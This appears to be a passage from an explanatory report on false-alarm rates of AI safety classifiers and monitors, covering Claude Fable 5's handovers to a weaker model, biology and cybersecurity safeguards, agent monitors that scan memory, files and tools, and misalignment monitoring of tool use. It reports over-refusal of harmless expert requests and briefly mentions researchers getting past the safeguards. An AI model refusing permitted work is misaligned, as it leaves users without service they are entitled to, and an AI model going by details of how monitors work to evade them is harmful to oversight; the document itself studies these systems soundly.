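The same experiments show how a change in the inputs can alter the rate at which they are flagged. The researchers set the thresholds of two designs to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On Anthropic's traffic, the same designs refused 0.073% and 0.038%. The change in inputs lowered the rate here, but it could as easily have raised it.

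#### Expert users get more false alarms

The false-alarm rate can be much higher for people who work on sensitive subjects than for users overall. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the paper on the first system, reports that the system wrongly flagged 1.50% of chemistry questions from MMLU, a general exam for language models, but 26.05% of those from GPQA, a harder set of graduate-level questions. Larger classifiers generally made fewer such mistakes, which suggests that the smaller ones were not good enough at chemistry. Cunningham and colleagues likewise found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the language-model classifiers did.

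The difference was greater for Fable 5. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the model scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that the safeguards had blocked. When Vals AI counted those questions as failures, the score fell to 55.56%, so the safeguards must have flagged at least 37.62% of the questions. On Vals AI's overall index, the same change lowered the score only from 75.14% to 74.92%.

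Individual users reported similar problems. A writer for Understanding AI asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and received an answer from the weaker model, although the same question later worked normally. SC Media quotes an IBM security researcher as saying that the model rejected even harmless tasks like reading a blog post. Reports like these are useful for identifying types of false alarm, but not for estimating how common they are.

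#### Deliberate false alarms

The figure of under 5% includes every handover, even those that Anthropic intended, so it is not a false alarm rate. It also can't be compared directly with the 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5, which is a share of queries rather than sessions. A monitor that flags 0.05% of queries independently would flag about 5% of 100-query sessions.

Anthropic deliberately accepted many of the false alarms on Fable 5. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through, and that it made this "safety margin" much larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. After researchers at Amazon found a way past the safeguards, Anthropic added a classifier that also flags more harmless requests during routine coding.

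Anthropic blocked almost all biology requests at launch. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a retrained classifier reduced biology-related handovers to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's own tests. Everyday health questions benefited most, while virology, toxicology and molecular design requests were still handed over. If the original classifier flagged nearly every biology request, an 85% reduction would leave about 15% flagged, which is still a high rate for a biologist.

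Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (September 2026) reported that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Anthropic said the safeguards on the new Fable 5.1 caused fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5. It defines a false positive here as a use the classifier is not intended to block. Under that definition, a harmless request that Anthropic blocks on purpose may not count, though the user is still interrupted.

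#### Monitoring agents

An AI agent reads much more than its user writes, so there are more chances for a false alarm. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, also from DeepLearning.AI, explains that Opus 5 uses a probe on activations followed by a second model, and that these checks cover memory, files, search results and connected tools. Content from any of these sources can trigger a switch to Opus 4.8, so a user who asks a harmless question may lose the stronger model because of a document someone else wrote.

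According to *Exstill*, OpenAI added misalignment monitoring to all tool use by its Astra model in external deployment, and noted that this takes significant computing power. Such a monitor looks for misbehaviour by the model itself, which makes it closer in purpose to an anomaly monitor than a filter for dangerous requests is. But it does not look for unfamiliar internal activity, so even a low false alarm rate would not show how often a novelty monitor would interrupt an agent doing legitimate work in a new way.
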